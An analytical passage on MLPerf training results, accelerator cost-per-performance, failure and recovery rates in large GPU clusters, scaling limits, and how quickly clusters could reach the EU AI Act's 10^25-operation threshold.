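Besides NVIDIA's GPUs, the only accelerators in the round were Google's TPU v5e and Intel's Gaudi 2. Intel completed the GPT-3 test in 153.58 minutes on 384 Gaudi 2 chips, less than half its June time, and attributes the improvement to adopting FP8. It completed the Stable Diffusion test in 20.2 minutes on 64 chips, using BF16.

The H100 was about twice as fast per chip as Intel's accelerator on both tests. On Stable Diffusion, 64 H100s took half as long as 64 Intel accelerators. On GPT-3, Intel used 983 chip-hours, and NVIDIA's 512-GPU system used about 495. Eos used about 700 GPU-hours for the same job, so comparing Intel's result with Eos instead would make the H100 look only 1.4 times as fast.

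The TPU v5e is harder to compare because the best absolute figure for it comes from a run Google did outside MLPerf, with smaller models. The Gaudi 2 speed below is calculated from its GPT-3 training time.

| Accelerator | Format | Trillion operations per second per chip |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | FP8 | 797 |
| Gaudi 2 | FP8 | about 360 to 400 |
| TPU v5e | BF16 | up to 132 |

By this measure, one H100 does the work of six v5e chips. With the v5e at $1.20 an hour, the H100 gives more training per dollar only if it rents for less than about $7.25 an hour. If INT8 makes the v5e 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast, that threshold drops to between about $5.20 and $6.

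H100 prices have been both above and below that line. *On the workflow, opportunities and challenges of developing foundation model in geophysics* (2025), a weak, second-hand source, repeats a figure of $4.25 an hour for 2023, which would put the H100 ahead. *Fine-Tuning and Serving Gemma 4 31B on Google Cloud TPU* (2026) gives Google's list price for a machine with two H100s as $22.12 an hour, or $11.06 per GPU. At that price, the v5e would be well ahead if the v5e's price had not changed.

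The comparison with Gaudi 2 also depends on price and system size. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Shows Intel Gaudi2 is 4x Better Performance Per Dollar* estimates that a Gaudi 2 costs less than half as much as an H100. The fourfold advantage in its headline comes from comparing 64 Gaudi 2s with 1,024 H100s on Stable Diffusion. The H100s were eight times as fast but would cost at least 32 times as much. As a reader pointed out in the comments, most of that difference comes from the scaling loss on NVIDIA's larger system. With 64 chips each, the H100 system is twice as fast at a little over twice the price, so performance per dollar is nearly equal.

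A job can cost less on slower chips if their price is low enough, as in the Gemma comparison. The same fine-tuning job took 3.34 hours and cost $56 on four TPU v5p chips, and took 5.39 hours and cost $119 on two H100s, although each H100 did more work per hour. On a test of writing code for chip design, the GPU-trained model got 70% of its attempts right and the TPU-trained one 64%. The test had only 156 problems, so the gap may be chance, but neither job had to reach a set quality before timing stopped.

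## What a four-minute run says about training that lasts months

The Eos and Azure runs showed that one training job can use more than 10,000 GPUs with useful efficiency, on rented machines as well as a company's own. Longer jobs have since confirmed this. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s at 41% model FLOPs utilization in a 16-bit format, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). ByteDance trained a GPT-3-sized model on 12,288 GPUs at 55.2% utilization, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults.

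A job that lasts weeks or months also has to survive broken hardware, which a four-minute run will probably never encounter.

### A failure every few hours

Meta counted 466 interruptions during 54 days of the Llama 3 run. It had planned 47 of them, such as firmware upgrades. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours on 16,384 GPUs. Meta attributes roughly 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. GPU problems were the largest category. They made up 58.7% according to the paper's text, but the counts in its table add up to 268 of the 419, or 64%.

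One faulty GPU can stop the whole job because the copies of the model train in sync. The operators then replace the machine and restart from the last checkpoint, losing any training done since.

The Llama 3 figures imply one unexpected interruption for every

16,384 GPUs × 54 days × 24 hours / 419 ≈ 50,700 GPU-hours

If its hardware failed at the same rate, a system with 10,752 GPUs would have a failure every 4.7 hours on average. The chance of a failure during a 3.92-minute run would be about 1.4%, and all three runs that MLCommons requires would finish without one about 96% of the time. Over the eight days that NVIDIA projected for a full training run, Eos would have about 40 failures on average.

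Submitters can lower the risk further by inspecting the machines first. Before its June 2026 runs, CoreWeave checked firmware, clock speeds and temperatures across the cluster and looked for hardware that was starting to degrade. These checks are good practice for any large job, but a machine that passes them can still break weeks into a run.

Forty failures are manageable with good software. Meta spent more than 90% of elapsed time on useful training, and its staff had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days. ByteDance reached 97% over three months on 9,600 GPUs, close to the size of Eos. At those rates, an eight-day run would take between 8.2 and 8.9 days with interruptions.

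Some faults slow a job without stopping it. Meta found that a single slow GPU could hold back thousands of others, and that throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day because midday heat affected the GPUs' clock speeds. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for large clusters, cites measurements in which slowdowns from network congestion lasted 72 minutes on average, 18 times as long as the whole Eos run.

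### Recovery at 100,000 GPUs

Bigger clusters fail more often and take longer to restart. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes both effects at Meta. Meta had still made progress on reliability. A recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs had an effective training time of 95–97% and 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, compared with about 3.8 in the Llama 3 run, assuming that run used eight GPUs per server.

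The hardest faults to find were numerical. Some GPUs occasionally produced wrong results without reporting an error, and Meta traced 37 interruptions from this and similar problems to seven machines. Each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped to enormous values.

Salpekar and colleagues expect a run on 100,000 GPUs to fail every 18 minutes and take up to 10 minutes to recover. A large part of the delay is reconnecting the GPUs, which takes 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds on 98,000. If each recovery took the full 10 minutes, 8 of every 18 minutes would go to training, an effective training time of 44%.

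The assumed 18 minutes between failures looks pessimistic next to Meta's own record of 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fail about every 50 minutes, and the same 10-minute recovery would leave 80% of the time for training. A newer cluster spread over several buildings may well fail more often than an established one, but the 44% figure depends heavily on the 18-minute assumption.

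Meta's remedy is to stop restarting everything. It divides the cluster into 12 groups of 8,192 GPUs, each with a full copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts, while the other 11 continue with slightly less data per update. The repaired group fetches the current state of the model from the others and contributes a gradient of zero until it has caught up. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that the whole system would then stand still for 3 minutes per failure and run with 11 groups for another 7:

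(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

Meta tested the method once, briefly, on 98,000 H100s. Losing a group stalled the system for about three minutes, and its return added another 100 seconds of delay. With those two delays, effective training time would be about 72%. The 80% figure seems to rely on two software fixes that Meta had not yet tried at full scale. The evidence that the method does no lasting harm to the model comes from much smaller experiments, on 256 GPUs.

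OpenAI has worked on the network instead. It trained its recent large models using a protocol called Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC), which spreads each connection's traffic over several paths so that losing one link slows the job a little instead of ending it. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (2026) describes a production job on 50,000 GPUs in which a fault took down four links at once. Three of them were connected to machines in the job, but the effect on training was relatively small. The paper also reports that OpenAI's training jobs had many network failures, and that very few of these failures stopped a job or slowed it much. Large clusters need this protection because they have so many links. If each link fails once every five years on average, a cluster with 100,000 links will lose one about every 26 minutes.

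### How many chips one job can use

Even a cluster that never broke down would eventually stop gaining from extra chips. Batch size is one reason, although a long run has more room to increase it than the benchmark does. The reference batch in the GPT-3 test is about 3 million tokens. Meta began training Llama 3 with batches of 4 million tokens, doubled them early in the run, and doubled them again to 16 million after 2.87 trillion tokens. It used smaller batches at first for stability and larger ones later for efficiency.

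Even a batch of 16 million tokens limits how many GPUs a job can use. With sequences of 8,192 tokens, it contains about 2,000 sequences. On 8,000 GPUs, Meta divided them among 64 copies of the model, or about 32 sequences each. On 16,000 GPUs, it used 128 copies with about 16 sequences each, and utilization fell slightly, from 43% to 41%, which Meta attributes to the smaller share per copy. With the same layout, each copy would get only two sequences on 131,000 GPUs and one on 262,000, leaving none for any further copies. Idle time in the pipelines would make the job very inefficient well before that point.

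An engineer could instead spread each copy of the model over more GPUs, but then the speed of moving data becomes the limit. *Azure Sets a New Performance Record for LLM Training Benchmark* (azinheidarshenas, 2026), a post on Microsoft's own blog, reports that in an 8,192-GPU run, communication between racks, mostly the exchange of gradients, added only about 20 milliseconds to a 1.27-second update.

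Azure achieved this by keeping tensor parallelism and other urgent traffic inside racks of 72 GPUs. Each GPU can exchange up to 1,800 gigabytes per second within its rack but only 100 between racks, so spreading a layer across racks would send the most urgent messages over links with an eighteenth of the capacity. Distance also adds delay. In Meta's network, a message between buildings takes 30 times as long to arrive as one within a rack.

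Dividing a calculation among more chips shortens each chip's part but doesn't shorten the delays in sending messages between chips. At some point, an update takes as long as its messages do, and adding chips no longer helps. Each update starts from the result of the previous one, so a run that needs a given number of updates has a minimum duration, however large the cluster.

Developers can still use more chips productively if they put more work into each update, with a bigger model or a bigger batch. Meta's test on 98,000 GPUs used a model with several trillion parameters, and each update took about 20 seconds. Meta used nine times as many GPUs as Eos, but each H100 sustained about 450 TFLOPS, not far below the 510 to 550 estimated for Eos. The jobs were very different, but the comparison shows why Eos's efficiency on a small fixed test is a poor guide to the largest cluster a developer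 could use.

### MLPerf rounds since 2023

Later entries have become faster without becoming much larger. The GB200 and newer GB300 listed below are NVIDIA Blackwell chips, the generation between the H100 and Vera Rubin. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only some of them for each token.

| Round | Test | GPUs | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | GPT-3 | 10,752 H100 | 3.92 |
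| June 2024 | GPT-3 | 11,616 H100 | 3.4 |
| November 2025 | Llama 3.1 405B | 5,120 Blackwell | 10 |
| June 2026 | Llama 3.1 405B | 8,192 GB200 | 7.07 |
| June 2026 | DeepSeek-V3 | 8,192 GB300 | 2.02 |
| November 2026 | DeepSeek-V3 | 1,024 GB300 | 8.03 |
| November 2026 | DeepSeek-V3 | 1,024 Vera Rubin | 4.14 |

Times on different tests are not comparable.

The largest systems in the round of 16 November 2026 had 10,240 GPUs. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that NVIDIA used that many GB300s for DeepSeek-V3 and that Azure used the same number of GB200s. According to NVIDIA (2026), its run had the fastest DeepSeek-V3 time of the round. The June 2024 entry with 11,616 H100s appears to have used the most GPUs in any round so far. The GB300 system almost certainly had more computing power, because NVIDIA has measured 1,648 TFLOPS per GB300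 on DeepSeek-V3, compared with 904 per H100 on the GPT-3 test.

Google (2026) published ten results in the same round, some on Ironwood, its seventh-generation TPU, and others on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs.

Companies still describe scaling generously. CoreWeave set the 2.02-minute record for DeepSeek-V3 on machines that it also rents to customers, which strengthens the case that rented systems can handle jobs of this size. But its "near-linear" scaling was 69% efficient, compared with 83% for Eos over a smaller increase in GPUs. CoreWeave also tells customers that they can speed up training "without seeing diminishing returns", but its largest run used 276 GPU-hours to reach the same result that its smallest reached in 189. Cisco was more precise in the same round, reporting 76–80% efficiency when it doubled the number of GPUs, in MLCommons' collection of submitters' statements.

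Azure's figure of 99.8% is for weak scaling, in which the work per GPU stays constant, and covers only the step from 7,168 to 8,192 GPUs, an increase of 14%. An update took 1.2734 seconds on the smaller system and 1.2712 on the larger. The usual formula gives 100.2%, so Azure seems to have divided the two times the wrong way round. The difference is trivial, and the result is good evidence of a stable network. But time per update does not account for any extra examples the model needs when the batch grows, so it cannot show that training finishes 14% sooner.

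Strong scaling can be highly efficient on smaller systems. On DeepSeek-V3, NVIDIA cut the time from 16 minutes to about four by going from 256 to 1,024 Vera Rubin GPUs. That is an efficiency of about 97%, which can fairly be called "near-linear".

NVIDIA went much further in June 2026, when it wrote that clusters of 8,192 GPUs can compress "standard multi-month training cycles into a matter of minutes or hours". Its own throughput figures do not support this. At 6,338 tokens per second per GPU, such a cluster would process about 52 million tokens per second if each GPU stayed that fast at this scale. Training on 10 trillion tokens would then take a little over two days, before any interruptions. Cutting months to days is a big improvement, but the two-minute score covers only a small part of such a run.

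### The size of frontier clusters

The biggest training systems are now about ten times the size of the biggest MLPerf entries. In October 2026, *MCCL* described OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI and Meta as racing to build single clusters of more than 100,000 accelerators. Salpekar and colleagues cite recent models trained on 100,000 to 200,000 GPUs. Even the 50,000-GPU job at OpenAI was more than four times as large as any MLPerf entry. In 2023, Google ran a job on 50,944 TPUs, though these were less powerful chips.

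MLPerf is voluntary, so AI laboratories don't have to enter these systems, and each organization chooses what to submit. The 19 partners that Koparkar lists for the November 2026 round are mostly companies that sell servers or cloud computing, and they don't include OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or xAI. A vendor can use a good score to win customers, but a laboratory that builds a cluster for its own models would have to assign engineers to the test and disclose details of its system to competitors.

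The tests would also be a poor fit for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. The largest batch in MLCommons' reference runs for Llama 3.1 405B has 4,608 sequences, so about 22 GPUs would have to share each sequence, and most of their capacity would go to waste. The largest MLPerf entry is therefore a lower bound on what the industry can run, and by late 2026 it is far below that limit.

### Reaching 10^25 operations

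The benchmark can still help estimate how quickly a cluster could train a model that falls under regulation. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer then has extra duties, such as assessing and reducing those risks. The European Commission can change the threshold.

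Eos sustained roughly 5.5 to 5.9 × 10^18 operations per second during the GPT-3 test. At the lower rate, it would reach the threshold after

10^25 / (5.5 × 10^18) ≈ 1.8 million seconds

or 21 days. The higher rate gives just under 20 days. Over three weeks, the Llama 3 failure rate implies more than 100 interruptions, which would add less than a day at an effective training time of 97% and a little over two days at 90%. On the other hand, a long run could use larger batches. At the speed per GPU that NVIDIA's 2025 recipe reaches, the threshold would be about two weeks away.

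The four-minute run used about 1.3 to 1.4 × 10^21 operations, less than one seven-thousandth of the threshold. A regulator who knows only that a company has 10,752 H100s, or that they finished a benchmark in four minutes, cannot tell whether the company has trained a model above the threshold, because that depends just as much on how long the training run lasted.

A training run on a frontier cluster could pass 10^25 operations within days. At the speed Meta measured on 98,000 H100s, it would take 2.6 days without interruptions, a little over three days with an effective training time of 80%, and about six days at 44%.
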